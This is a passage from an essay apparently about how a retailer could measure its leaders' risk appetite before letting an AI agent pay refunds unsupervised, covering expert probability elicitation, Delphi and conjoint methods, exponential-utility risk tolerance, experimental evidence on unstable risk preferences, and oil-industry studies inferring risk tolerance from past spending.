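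The argument fails if the employees who used to approve refunds have left, because the retailer can't quickly return to human approval. It gave up that option when it cut their jobs, quite possibly in a budget meeting where nobody mentioned risk appetite.

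## How can leaders be asked how much failure they would accept?

A retailer that has not yet let its AI agent pay refunds has no breaches to study. It can still ask its leaders how much failure they would accept, but a director asked this directly will probably say "as little as possible". Actuaries and decision analysts developed more useful questions long before AI agents existed.

### Separating "how likely" from "how acceptable"

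How often the agent will fail is a factual question, so the retailer should ask the people who know most about the agent and about refund fraud to estimate it. The people who run the firm should decide how much failure to accept, because that is a matter of preference. A director who calls the agent too risky may expect more failures than the engineers do, in which case a successful pilot could change her mind. If she instead minds failures more than they do, a pilot probably won't change it.

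Colleagues can easily mistake a leader's doubts about a forecast for an unwillingness to take risks. In an example from SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), the president of a company called Positronics lets analysts measure his attitude to risk and show the result to his managers. The managers are surprised at how much risk he would take, because they have been discarding ventures they assumed he would find too risky. He had often turned ventures down because he thought the people presenting them had overstated the probability of success.

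Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described in 1972 how to interview experts for probabilities, in a paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). The interviewer first defines the quantity so exactly that a clairvoyant could give its value without asking what the interviewer meant. "The agent's error rate" fails this test, while "the number of refunds over $100 that the agent pays next year to customers who are not entitled to them under the returns policy" comes much closer. The quantity must also be outside the firm's control. The number of wrong refunds depends on whether an employee approves each one, which the firm decides, so the interviewer has to ask about the number with approval and without it separately.

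The interviewer then asks the fraud investigator to choose between two bets instead of asking her for a percentage. She wins a prize on the first bet if the agent pays more than 500 wrong refunds, and the same prize on the second if a spinner stops on the orange part of a wheel. The interviewer changes the size of the orange part until the investigator can't choose between the bets. The orange share of the wheel is then her probability that the agent will pay more than 500 wrong refunds. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein thought it dangerous to let even trained statisticians do this alone, because nobody would be there to notice their biases.

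Experts also tend to be too sure of themselves. Another paper in the collection, by E. C. Capen, describes a true-or-false test on which people who felt 90% certain were right about 65% of the time. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of combining experts' estimates that allows for this. Each expert first gives ranges for quantities in the same subject that the analyst already knows. On the real question, the analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges contained the truth about as often as they should and were still narrow enough to be informative. A retailer could test its experts on error rates they haven't seen from earlier pilots. Preferences can't be tested this way, because nobody can look up whether a director is correct to accept one wrong refund in a thousand.

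Very rare failures are the hardest to estimate, and Spetzler and Staël von Holstein left them for another paper. But they suggested building a more detailed model when an expert struggles to estimate a quantity. An engineer who can't directly estimate the chance of a disastrous fraud might still be able to say that there is a 20% chance of a fraudster finding wording that makes the agent pay every time and, if that happens, a 5% chance that nobody notices for a week. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of disaster.

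### What the leaders mean by risk

In *Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences* (2005), Ruhm, Atkins and colleagues described how an insurer could find out its leaders' risk preferences. They wrote as a working party of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance actuaries. The leaders would first agree on what "risk" means. The working party suggested keeping the chief executive, the chief financial officer and two other senior people in a room until they had agreed on a measurable definition with a time frame.

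Even actuaries need this step. Those in property insurance often think of risk as the eventual loss on a group of policies, which can take decades to emerge. Many in life insurance worry more about the balance sheet over the next year. The two groups can talk about risk without noticing that they mean different things. At the retailer, the finance director might mean the money the agent loses in a year, while the head of customer service might mean customers with valid claims who get nothing.

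Ruhm and colleagues wanted the leaders to agree on a sentence before they argued about numbers. The retailer's could be "no mistake by the agent should leave a customer out of pocket for long", and the leaders would then have to decide how long is too long. The measure they choose should be objective, and managers should be able to trace a change in it to its cause. Ruhm and colleagues also preferred a roughly correct measure that everyone accepts to a perfect one that the main decision makers distrust. That is sensible up to a point, but everyone at the retailer may accept the number of complaints, which is a poor guide to wrong payments. Ruhm and colleagues did warn that a firm's culture can blind it to real risks.

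### Asking them one at a time

The interviewer next sees each leader alone. Their answers will differ partly for reasons that have little to do with the agent, and these are easier to spot before the leaders have heard one another. According to Ruhm and colleagues, a new chief executive who has come to "fix things" may take risks that the previous managers avoided, or drop everything of theirs that looked risky. A manager close to retirement may refuse anything that could go wrong this year but hardly worry about hazards that would take several years to appear. It also helps to ask each question in several forms, since wording alone can turn a cautious answer into a bold one.

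Ruhm and colleagues suggested reconciling the answers using the Delphi method, in which a group answers questions in rounds. An analyst at the retailer might first ask each leader what would make them switch off the agent. The finance director says a loss of $1 million in a month, the head of customer service says fifty refusals of valid claims in a week, and the company's lawyer says any fraud that succeeds twice. The analyst circulates the answers, usually without names, and asks for reasons. When a round produces no new ideas, the leaders rank the proposals and see the scores.

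The leaders may reach agreement through this method, or they may only learn why one of them disagrees. A disagreement that lasts through several rounds is worth recording. If the lawyer would stop the agent after two frauds costing $300 and the finance director would wait until losses reached $1 million, a limit of $500,000 reflects neither view. Someone with authority has to choose, and Ruhm and colleagues accepted that the group might only advise that person. They also warned that an organizer could misuse the method to impose a decision already made.

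### Choosing between imaginary agents

Leaders who agree on what matters may still not know how much of one thing they would give up for another. Car buyers present market researchers with the same problem, because they all want a car that is cheap, roomy and economical. The researchers often use conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products that differ in several features, and the analyst infers from their choices how much each feature matters. Ruhm and colleagues proposed using the method for risk, although their worked example was about cars.

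A version for the refund agent could use four features with three levels each.

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved each month | 600 hours | 400 hours | 200 hours |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 refunds | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Worst loss from one incident | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Reversibility | The retailer can cancel any payment for 24 hours | The retailer gets money back only if the customer cooperates | The retailer cannot get money back |

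A leader might choose between an agent that saves 600 hours and gets 10 decisions wrong per 1,000 and one that saves 200 hours and gets 1 wrong per 1,000. She might also choose between a worst loss of $5 million with payments that the retailer can cancel and a worst loss of $500,000 with payments that it can't recover. Because the questions include the error rates, her choices don't depend on her guess about how often the agent fails.

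The car survey compared two features at a time and needed 54 choices for three features. The same design would need 108 choices for four features, but in half of them one agent would be better on both features compared. The retailer can leave those out and ask the other 54, which a director could answer in under half an hour.

Ruhm and colleagues scored the car survey by counting how often a buyer chose each level and subtracting the lowest count for that feature. Their imaginary family of four scored two seats at 0, four seats at 17 and six seats at 19, so nearly all the benefit came from the step from two seats to four. If a director's scores for wrong decisions followed the same pattern, she would care a great deal about reducing them from 10 per 1,000 to 3 and very little about reducing them from 3 to 1. Her preferences would then give the retailer little reason to pay for the last improvement.

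This scoring adds up the values of the separate features, but for agents the value of one feature probably depends on the others. For example, the retailer may tolerate ten wrong decisions per 1,000 only if it can cancel payments. To test for this, the analyst would have to show the directors agents described by all four features and fit a statistical model to their choices. The analyst should also look for levels that a director never accepts. If a director turns down every agent with a worst loss of $5 million, however much time it saves, she has set a limit, and it would be a mistake to calculate what benefit would make up for it.

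Directors can't settle every trade-off, because some of the losses fall on other people. Ronald Howard's essay on life-and-death decisions, in Howard and Matheson's collection, argued that only the person at risk, or someone that person has chosen, can ethically decide whether a risk to life is worth taking. He wrote that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent. A wrongly refused refund is a small harm, and the customer can shop elsewhere. But hospital directors are the wrong people to weigh nurses' hours against patients' deaths when deciding whether to let an agent schedule treatment.

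### One question about a gamble

When the possible harm is a loss of the firm's own money, one question gives a rough value for R, the dollar amount that describes how averse to risk a decision maker is. The version in Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance*, a short post about an article by the decision analyst Bob Clemen, asks for the largest X at which the person would accept an even chance of winning $X or losing half that amount.

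Leaders should answer on behalf of the company and think of sums that matter to it. At seminars that SmartOrg describes, senior executives from large companies bid for the right to play a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing. The average winnings would be $100, but most bid between $40 and $60. A bid of $60 implies an R of about $110, and a company with that R would turn down almost every investment it saw.

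To calculate R from X, the analyst needs a utility function, a formula for how much each sum of money is worth to the decision maker. The decision maker prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. Her certainty equivalent for a gamble is the guaranteed amount she values as much as the gamble.

Howard showed in Howard and Matheson's collection that one extra assumption almost fixes the formula. Suppose that adding the same sum, Δ, to every outcome of a gamble always raises its certainty equivalent by Δ. If the gamble pays *x* and its certainty equivalent is *c*, then for every Δ

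average of *u*(*x* + Δ) = *u*(*c* + Δ).

Differentiate this once and then again with respect to Δ, and set Δ to zero. The average of *u*′(*x*) equals *u*′(*c*), and the average of *u*″(*x*) equals *u*″(*c*). The ratio of the two averages is therefore the same for every gamble with that certainty equivalent, which is possible only if *u*″/*u*′ is a constant. If the constant is zero, utility is a straight line and the decision maker judges by expected value alone. For someone averse to risk it is negative. Writing it as −1/R, and setting the utility of zero to zero, gives

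*u*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*/R).

A leader who is indifferent to the gamble gives it the same utility as doing nothing, so ½*u*(X) + ½*u*(−X/2) = 0. Substituting the formula gives

exp(−X/R) + exp(X/2R) = 2.

If *y* stands for exp(X/2R), this becomes *y*³ − 2*y*² + 1 = 0, which factors into (*y* − 1)(*y*² − *y* − 1) = 0. The solution *y* = 1 means no bet. The only other positive solution is *y* = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. X is therefore 2R × ln 1.618, which is about 0.96R, so a leader whose largest X is $19 million has an R of about $20 million.

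SmartOrg gives a second question that can check the first. The leader names the largest X for which she would accept a three-in-four chance of winning X and a one-in-four chance of losing X. Under the same formula, that amount is R × ln 3, or about 1.10R. A leader with an R of $20 million should therefore answer about $19 million to the first question and $22 million to the second. If she answers $19 million and $60 million, either the formula does not describe her preferences or she has misunderstood a question. The president of Positronics tried several such methods, and his answers varied considerably.

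The assumption behind the formula is also doubtful for very large losses, because it implies that a company's willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on how much money it has. That is reasonable for a gamble that would barely change the company's finances, but not for one that could use up most of its risk capacity.

### An agent that saves $2 million a year

Suppose the refund agent would save the retailer $2 million a year, with a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $50 million. Its expected value is $2 million − 0.01 × $50 million, or $1.5 million a year. In millions of dollars, its certainty equivalent is

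2 − R × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(50/R)).

If R is $20 million, exp(50/R) is about 12.2, the logarithm is 0.106, and the certainty equivalent is 2 − 2.12, or −$0.12 million, so a leader with that R should turn the agent down. If R is $100 million, the certainty equivalent is $1.35 million and the agent is clearly worth having.

| R | Certainty equivalent | Highest yearly chance of failure worth accepting |
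|---|---|---|
| $20 million | −$0.12 million | 0.9% |
| $100 million | $1.35 million | 3.1% |
| $500 million | $1.47 million | 3.8% |
| No aversion to risk | $1.50 million | 4.0% |

The last column connects R to the experts' estimates. If the experts can't decide whether the chance of failure is 0.5% or 2%, a leader with an R of $100 million can approve the agent anyway. A leader with an R of $20 million would approve it at 0.5% and reject it at 2%, so she has reason to pay for a longer pilot.

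The retailer may not need an exact R either. SmartOrg recommends repeating the calculation with different values to see where the decision changes. At a 1% chance of failure, it changes at an R of about $20.8 million, so a leader only has to say whether R is above or below that figure. A firm that already runs such an agent has acted as if its R were higher.

The result for $20 million needs more caution than the others. According to SmartOrg, the formula normally works only when no outcome is much larger than R, and this loss is two and a half times R. The book also gives a shortcut, which subtracts the variance divided by 2R from the expected value. At an R of $100 million, the shortcut gives $1.38 million, which is close to the exact answer. At $20 million, it gives a gain of $0.88 million, while the full formula gives a loss of $0.12 million. Rare, very large losses, which an agent might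 produce, cause this error. SmartOrg expects decision makers to examine the possible outcomes directly when the stakes are this high, and a director should do so before she rejects the agent over such a small calculated loss.

### What other companies answered

A board that can't agree on X could use a figure from other companies. In the mid-1970s Howard assessed R for three large oil and chemical companies by questioning their top managers. SmartOrg prints the results in millions of dollars.

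| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2,300 | 16,000 | 31,000 |
| Net income | 120 | 700 | 1,900 |
| Book value of equity | 1,000 | 6,500 | 12,000 |
| Market value | 940 | 4,600 | 9,900 |
| R | 150 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At all three companies, R is about a sixth of book value, about a fifth of market value, and a little more than net income. But three companies in related industries are weak evidence for a general rule, and SmartOrg warns that the ratios vary widely between companies.

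Such rules can also give very different values of R. When Bickel applied them to ExxonMobil, he got $0.24 billion, $18.5 billion and $70.4 billion. The book-value and market-value rules were closer for ConocoPhillips, at $8.8 billion and $16.2 billion, because its market value was only about one and a half times its book value. Suppose the retailer has a book value of $120 million and a market value of $500 million, a ratio slightly above the average Bickel gave for the thirty companies in the Dow Jones index. R would be $20 million at a sixth of book value and $100 million at a fifth of market value, so the retailer would reject the agent under the first rule and accept it under the second.

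### Should a large firm be cautious at all?

Smith would consider both figures too low for a company whose shareholders have spread their money widely. In his example, a shareholder with a personal R of $100,000 and $10,000 invested in a company worth $10 billion would want the company's R to be $100 billion, ten times its market value. Smith showed that this multiple depends on only two things:

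company's R ÷ company's value = *p* / *f*,

where *p* is the shareholder's own R as a fraction of her wealth, and *f* is the fraction of her wealth that she has invested in the company. For this shareholder *p* is 1/6 and *f* is 1/60. Smith judged that if shareholders have no more than about 5% of their wealth in a company, its R should be at least its whole market value. For the retailer that means $500 million or more, at which the agent is worth almost its full expected value.

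Smith could get an R as low as a sixth of the company's value only by assuming a shareholder with a *p* of 1/6 who had everything she owned in the company. A manager whose savings and career both depend on the firm is roughly in that position, and managers are the people analysts interview. That could explain cautious answers, but Smith suspected that most managers try to serve the firm and are cautious because they feel losses more keenly than gains and judge each gamble as if it were the only one. He recommended urging them to think like shareholders while they answer. In a case he cites from 1968, a management team became comfortable with less cautious policies after a long discussion about "playing the odds". An analyst who encourages such a discussion helps form the leaders' risk appetite as well as measure it, much as Power thought organizations should do.

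Smith's conclusion covers only risks that are independent of other risks in the economy. A clerk's mistake at one retailer is independent in this sense, but an agent's may not be. If many companies build their agents on the same model, one fraudster's trick could work on all of them in the same week, and a shareholder who owns a little of each would lose on all of them. The retailer's directors should therefore be more cautious about that kind of failure than Smith's multiple implies.

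Bickel accepted Smith's starting point and found that most of the hidden costs of a bad result justify little caution. He assumed that financial distress would destroy a fifth of the firm's value, and still got an R of five to six times that value. Even when he assumed that raising an extra dollar of outside money cost another dollar, R stayed above a third of market value.

Managers' own exposure to the company's risks justified more risk aversion. Shareholders want a chief executive to own part of the company so that she works hard for it, but they have to pay her for bearing its risks. Bickel assumed that chief executives hold about a third of their wealth in company stock and are moderately averse to risk. His estimates of R ranged from a fifth of market value or less for some companies to as much as five times market value for others. He concluded that this gave some support to the market-value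 rule and very little to the book-value rule.

Bickel and Smith differ over what to expect of managers. Smith pointed to their legal duty to set their own finances aside. Bickel replied that nearly every company ties executives' pay to results because it doesn't expect them to fulfill that duty, and it must then accept the caution that such pay creates.

Bickel's defense works better for the $50 million failure than for everyday mistakes. He cites a study of American companies between 1974 and 1986 in which the median chief executive lost $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders lost. At that rate, the failure would cost the retailer's chief executive about $160,000, while a wrong refund of $100 would cost her 33 cents.

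Even the lowest R in the example implies almost no caution about small sums. With R at $20 million, an even chance of losing $20,000 is only $2.50 worse than a certain loss of $10,000. A board that still wants an employee to approve every small refund must be worried about something besides the money, such as unfair refusals or a fault that repeats a thousand times before anyone notices. The interviewer should ask the directors what that worry is.

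## How well do such answers predict behaviour?

A director who would accept an even chance of winning $19 million or losing half that has an R of about $20 million. The retailer can rely on that figure only if she would give much the same answer to a different question and would act on it once a real agent was losing money. Economists and psychologists have tested both conditions many times, though mostly on members of the public playing for small sums.

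### One person, several answers

For the Basel-Berlin Risk Study, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. In some, they rated their willingness to take risks or reported habits such as smoking and gambling. In others, they made choices, usually for money, such as picking between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared the results in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* using correlations, which are 0 for unrelated measures and 1 for measures that agree perfectly. The average correlation was 0.20 between self-ratings and 0.08 between behavioral tasks. When the researchers ranked participants from most to least daring on each task, the rankings agreed barely more than random ones would.

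*The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), by Pedroni and co-authors, looked for the reason using the behavioral tasks from the same study. According to the team's summary on a University of Basel website, people changed strategy from task to task, and not very systematically. Even the parameters of models fitted to their choices agreed poorly across tasks, so a formula like the one for R would not have solved the problem. The Max Planck Society's *Risk preference is a relatively stable personality trait* adds that behavior depended on whether a task looked like a game or presented the risk abstractly.

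Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures and 579,114 respondents in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. The average correlation between measures was 0.17, well below the 0.5 minimum that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives for measures of the same thing. Some of the disagreement is noise, because people don't give identical answers even when asked the same question twice. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for self-ratings and 0.25 for behavioral tasks. But differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

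### Confused, or choosing differently on purpose?

The director's answers may vary because she misunderstood a question, which the interviewer can explain better. But if she really is bolder in some situations than in others, no explanation will produce a single R. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, tried to distinguish these two causes by giving 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks. In one, students collected boxes worth 50 cents each from a set of 100, knowing that one box hid a bomb that would wipe out all their earnings from the task. The other three offered lotteries or sure sums.

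For each choice, the researchers worked out the range of risk aversion that could explain it and checked whether the ranges from different tasks overlapped. On average, they overlapped in 2.8 of the 6 possible pairs, compared with 1.3 if students had chosen at random. The results looked much as if each student had approached each task independently of the others. The estimates also differed enough between tasks to matter. The average estimate from one task implied that an even chance of €2 or €20 was worth about €9.20 to a student, while the average from another implied about €7.00.

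After each task, the students rated how risky their choice had been, and on average they gave higher ratings to the tasks in which they had taken more risk. Neither skill with numbers nor understanding of the tasks predicted who would be consistent. Holzmeister and Stefan concluded that the students knew their risk-taking varied, and that economists should stop assuming that equivalent tasks reveal the same preference. That seems right, but a director could know that she had been bold on one question and cautious on the next, and still not know which answer should govern the refund agent.

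Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022), in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, asked 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers to make hypothetical choices about their own pensions, using three methods. Only about 10% of members answered consistently across the methods, and a simulation in which half the answers were random produced about the same figure. The researchers suggest that members may have been confused or not known what they wanted.

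Their third method weakens this conclusion. It inferred risk aversion from how people divided money between an earlier and a later payment, both of them certain. Its results barely correlated with those of the other two methods, which both used pension gambles with even odds and had a correlation of 0.46 with each other. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from treating a question about patience as a question about risk. Stability was also more common among white-collar workers and high earners, which is mildly encouraging for interviews with directors.

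### When words do better than lottery choices

Economists have generally trusted choices with money at stake more than what people say about themselves, because people risk nothing by describing themselves inaccurately. *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023), a paper circulated by the Dutch pensions network Netspar, compared the two methods in 4,282 Dutch workers, many of them self-employed. The participants rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, in general and in money, career and health. They also completed four kinds of task in which they chose between lotteries or divided money between dates. One in five received a payment, of up to €186.

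Participants answered all but one type of question twice, in slightly different versions or some time apart, so the researchers could correct for noise. Frey and colleagues used a simpler form of such a correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.3 to 0.6. Bokern and colleagues' method had a similar effect. Correlations between different lists of lottery choices rose from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88, so the lists had more in common than the raw correlations showed. Correlations between the paid tasks and the self-ratings stayed low, at 0.39 or less.

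Bokern and colleagues then compared the answers with seven kinds of behavior. Data on people's savings, investments, debts and self-employment came from government registers, and participants reported how well they had followed advice on distancing and handwashing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Every self-rating had a statistically significant link with at least six of the seven behaviors, while no paid task was linked with more than three. In the sample, 30% of people owned investments, and a person whose willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation higher was 11 percentage points more likely to own them. Removing everyone who had shown any confusion about the tasks improved the paid choices' predictions of who owned investments, but did little for the other behaviors.

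These results suggest that what people do is not always better evidence than what they say. Choosing between lotteries is behaviour, but it is small-scale and artificial, and it predicted larger decisions poorly. Self-ratings may do better because, as Frey and colleagues suggest, people answer them by remembering what they have done. This also makes their success less impressive, since someone who runs her own business may call herself a risk-taker because she runs it. A director who has never been responsible for an AI agent has no such memories to draw on.

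The Dutch study does not vindicate risk appetite statements either. Its participants were describing themselves to researchers, with no supervisor to satisfy. The Australian firms that ASIC examined had written their statements for others to read, and then operated outside them for months or years. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* points out that paying for choices matters most when one answer makes people look good. For example, people who rate themselves as very generous may give away little when they have $100 in hand. A firm that says "We have no tolerance for wrong payments" is also giving an answer that makes it look good.

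Choices do predict behaviour better than stated preferences when the later decision closely resembles them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 74% of each person's later lottery choices from the earlier ones, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two well-selected choices were as useful as the instructions. When the model wrote instructions based on a person's choices, accuracy was 73%, so people's main difficulty was putting their preferences into words. Among people for whom one method worked better, only 56% had picked that method, which is not clearly better than guessing.

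Ellis and Huang's experiment used lottery choices to predict other lottery choices, while the Dutch research used them to predict savings and handwashing. If answers better predict decisions that resemble the question, a director's choices between imaginary refund agents should be a better guide to which real agent she would approve than her answer about a coin toss. An analyst could also write a rule based on her choices and ask whether she accepts it, instead of asking her to write one.

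### Thirty-six people in one oil company

In *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*, Walls surveyed geoscientists and engineers whose job was to recommend how BP Exploration should spend its money. The company spent about $300 million a year looking for oil and gas. He sent the questionnaire to 39 people, and 36 replied. Each saw ten hypothetical drilling ventures and chose what share the company should take, from none to all of it.

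The first venture had an even chance of gaining $4.2 million or losing $1.4 million. Under the exponential formula, the best share of it is

R × ln 3 ÷ $5.6 million,

so someone who chose 75% had an R of about $3.8 million. Walls averaged the results over the ventures for each person. The most cautious employee had an R of about $2.4 million and the least cautious about $8.3 million, although both worked for the same company and saw the same ventures. Converted to R, his averages for each group were:

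| | Staff | Supervisors | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoscientists | $2.8 million | $3.8 million | $4.7 million |
| Engineers | $5.3 million | $4.9 million | $4.2 million |

Walls concluded that geoscientists were more cautious than engineers, and staff more cautious than supervisors and managers. He warned that cautious staff might reject risky projects that senior managers would have wanted. The difference between the disciplines holds up if each person counts once, but his published averages and spreads only weakly support a difference between staff and the seven managers. Among the engineers, staff were the boldest. Walls did not find that the effect of rank depended significantly on discipline, but with so few people in each group he could easily have missed it if it did.

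The differences between these figures are more reliable than their absolute level. One small venture offered an even chance of gaining $2.6 million or losing $0.4 million, and anyone who took less than a 100% share appeared from that choice to have an R of $1.2 million or less. Walls left out the choices of 100% because they only show that R is above some value. His questions could therefore have produced low values of R partly because the sums were small. The rule of thumb designed for units like this one, a quarter of the exploration budget, would have given an R of $75 million. Walls also did not check the answers against the ventures the company took on.

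Averaging different people's R is riskier still. Walls called it "particularly open to criticism" because it assumes that executives compromise exactly at the average. Suppose five of the retailer's leaders have an R of $10 million, $15 million, $18 million, $40 million and $100 million. The refund agent with a 1% yearly chance of losing $50 million is worth accepting only if R is above about $20.8 million. The average R is $36.6 million, so the retailer should accept the agent, although three of the five would refuse it. Walls averaged 1/R instead, as analysts often do. This gives an R of $19.4 million for the same five people, so the retailer should refuse. The decision would therefore depend on which average the analyst chose, and no director would notice.

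### Asking a board

Most of this research concerns individuals risking small sums of their own, or sums the experimenters had just given them. Directors decide together, and the losses fall on shareholders and customers. Participants are also told the odds, while a board has only experts' estimates. One of the Dutch lists changed the chance of winning in steps of ten percentage points, which is far too coarse for an agent that might fail disastrously once in a hundred years. The retailer therefore can't use the correlations to estimate how far off its own directors' answers will be. However, there is little reason to think that directors are immune to the wording of a question, and a board that hears a single figure for R should ask what other questions the analyst tried.

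*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) recommends using several techniques, because disagreement between them reveals inconsistencies that a single technique would hide. The retailer could use the gamble question, the choice between imaginary agents, and a rating of willingness to take risks with customers' refunds. If there is time for only one kind of question about money, the retailer could ask people to value gambles, which the same paper found more precise than asking them to choose between gambles, at least if their preferences are stable. The wording of the valuation question also matters. IZA World of Labor notes that people asked for the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble tend to name a high one, as they would at the start of a negotiation, which makes them look fonder of risk than they are.

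Repeating the questions a few weeks later helps to separate noise from real disagreement. If errors are independent, *k* repetitions raise a reliability of *r* to

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A director would have to complete a task with a reliability of 0.25 nearly five times to match the reliability of a single self-rating, 0.61. Few directors would agree to this, and repetition cannot remove errors caused by the task's format. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, that score was not much more stable over six months than the scores from the separate tasks.

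The analyst should then show the board every answer and the value of R at which the decision changes, here $20.8 million. If a director's answers imply an R of $30 million, $60 million and $200 million, she is inconsistent but would accept the agent each time. If they imply $12 million, $25 million and $90 million, she would reject the agent at the first value and accept it at the other two, and an average would hide that disagreement. She needs to look at the possible outcomes again and say which of them she could tolerate.

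The answers also depend on who is asked. A survey of the finance department would measure only that department's risk appetite, and at BP Exploration people's discipline seems to have mattered more than their rank. The retailer should question the directors who will approve the agent and, separately, the operations manager who can switch off the approval step on a busy afternoon. If his R is five times theirs, the directors' answers will poorly predict what the agent is allowed to do.

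## What can be inferred from a firm's past decisions?

Directors' answers about imaginary gambles change with the wording, but most firms have also taken real gambles, and their records show what some of those cost. Oil companies are well suited to a study of past decisions because they repeatedly pay large sums for a chance of finding oil. *Risk propensity and firm performance* (Walls and Dyer, 1996) used data from 1983 to 1990 to work out which value of R would make oil companies' spending sensible. Walls, who also ran the survey at BP Exploration, later examined the 50 largest American oil companies from 1983 to 2002.

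### From the price to R

An analyst who knows a company's R can calculate the certainty equivalent of a drilling venture, which is the most the company should pay for it. Walls and Dyer's method works backward from what the company paid to find the R that makes the payment equal to the certainty equivalent.

*Financial risk-taking and performance* (Walls, 2006) gives the example of a well with a 40% chance of gaining $50 million and a 60% chance of losing $10 million. Its expected value is $14 million. Under the exponential formula, a company that would pay at most $5 million for this venture has an R of about $41 million, and one that would pay at most $9 million has an R of about $81 million.

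Walls couldn't see the odds of individual wells. He reconstructed each company's typical projects from its annual filings with the American securities regulator, which report budgets, lease costs, wells drilled, success rates and additions to reserves. He then treated the exploration budget as the price. With the exponential formula, the certainty equivalents of independent ventures add up, so he could analyze a whole year's drilling as one large gamble. He described that gamble by its average and variance. Rearranging the variance shortcut for the certainty equivalent then gives

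R ≈ variance ÷ (2 × (expected value − price)).

For the well at $5 million this gives $48 million, which is reasonably close to the exact answer of $41 million.

The method's weak point is its reliance on the price paid, because a company seldom pays the most it would be willing to pay. If it bought the well for $5 million but would have gone up to $9 million, the method gives an R about half the true value.

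### Correcting for size

Large companies can afford larger gambles, so R by itself mostly shows how big a company is. According to Bickel, Walls and Dyer proposed that R grows with size, but more slowly:

R = *aS*ᵇ, with *b* between 0 and 1.

*S* is a measure of size, for which Walls used a standardized estimate of the company's discounted future cash flows. He fitted a line to the whole group and calculated each company's Risk Tolerance Ratio by dividing its R by the value the line predicts for a company of that size. In his illustration, a company with an *S* of $1 billion has a predicted R of $100 million. If its actual R is $50 million, its ratio is 0.5. A company a tenth as large, with an actual R of $20 million and a predicted R of $15 million, has a ratio of 1.33, so it takes more risk for its size than the larger company, although its gambles are smaller.

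In 2000, Chevron's ratio was 0.65 and Conoco's was 2.93. Chevron and Texaco were consistently more cautious than their size predicted, while Shell Oil was consistently bolder. A difference that lasts for years is unlikely to be noise, but it may reflect something other than risk tolerance. Because the ratio only compares companies with one another, a typical company would still score about 1 if the whole industry were too cautious.

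The dollar figures behind the ratios are hard to believe. The average R was $15.4 million for exploration and production in the United States and $26.0 million abroad. Chevron's R averaged $5 million in the United States, which implies that it should have refused an even chance of winning $10 million or losing $5 million. For the merged ChevronTexaco in 2005, the rules of thumb that Bickel compared gave values of R from $186 million to $24.8 billion. Smith also noticed that Walls and Dyer's values were much smaller than those analysts get by interviewing executives.

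Chevron's average R abroad was $29 million, nearly six times its R at home, although a company with one consistent attitude to risk should have the same R in both places. Walls called the general gap between home and abroad "somewhat of an artifact of the study approach", because foreign ventures usually need more capital and carry more risk. Under the formula, multiplying every amount in a venture by ten, including the price, also multiplies the implied R by ten. A company that always pays about a third of a venture's expected value will therefore seem more tolerant of risk on big wells than on small ones.

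### Did the bolder companies do better?

Walls and Dyer suggested that a company can have the wrong attitude to risk, and that this should lead to lower returns or financial distress. They found that decisions about risk policy significantly affected performance. Walls's longer study grouped companies by their ratio and compared their returns on exploration and production assets.

| Risk Tolerance Ratio | Observations | Average return | Standard deviation |
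|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5 | 84 | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 119 | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 201 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 or less | 107 | 2.5% | 14.0% |

Walls concluded that the most risk-tolerant companies earned significantly more and that the others had been too cautious. He also thought the results pointed to an optimal level of risk tolerance, but the highest group has no upper limit, so the table can't show the level at which more risk tolerance would begin to reduce earnings.

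It is also unclear whether boldness caused the higher returns. *Ex ante risk propensity and firm performances*, a dissertation on the same industry, criticizes the common practice of measuring a company's risk-taking by how much its returns varied afterwards. Comparing that variation with returns from the same period can't separate cause from effect. Measuring risk-taking from spending avoids part of the problem, because the company spends before it knows the result. But Walls's inputs included success rates and additions to reserves, which are results. A company that has had a few good years also has more cash to drill with, so profits could make it bolder. Since the 511 observations come from only 50 companies, a handful with a good decade could account for much of the gap in returns.

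### The same decision, two explanations

Suppose the retailer has already let its refund agent pay claims without approval, with the same $2 million yearly saving and possible $50 million failure as before. Its R must then be at least about $9 million if it believed the yearly chance of failure was 0.1%, about $21 million if it believed the chance was 1%, and $88 million if it believed the chance was 3%. Above 4%, the agent loses money on average, so no degree of risk aversion can explain the decision.

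A cautious retailer that trusts its agent will make the same decisions as a bold retailer that doesn't. Collecting more decisions won't tell the two apart if each retailer's optimism about its agent stays the same.

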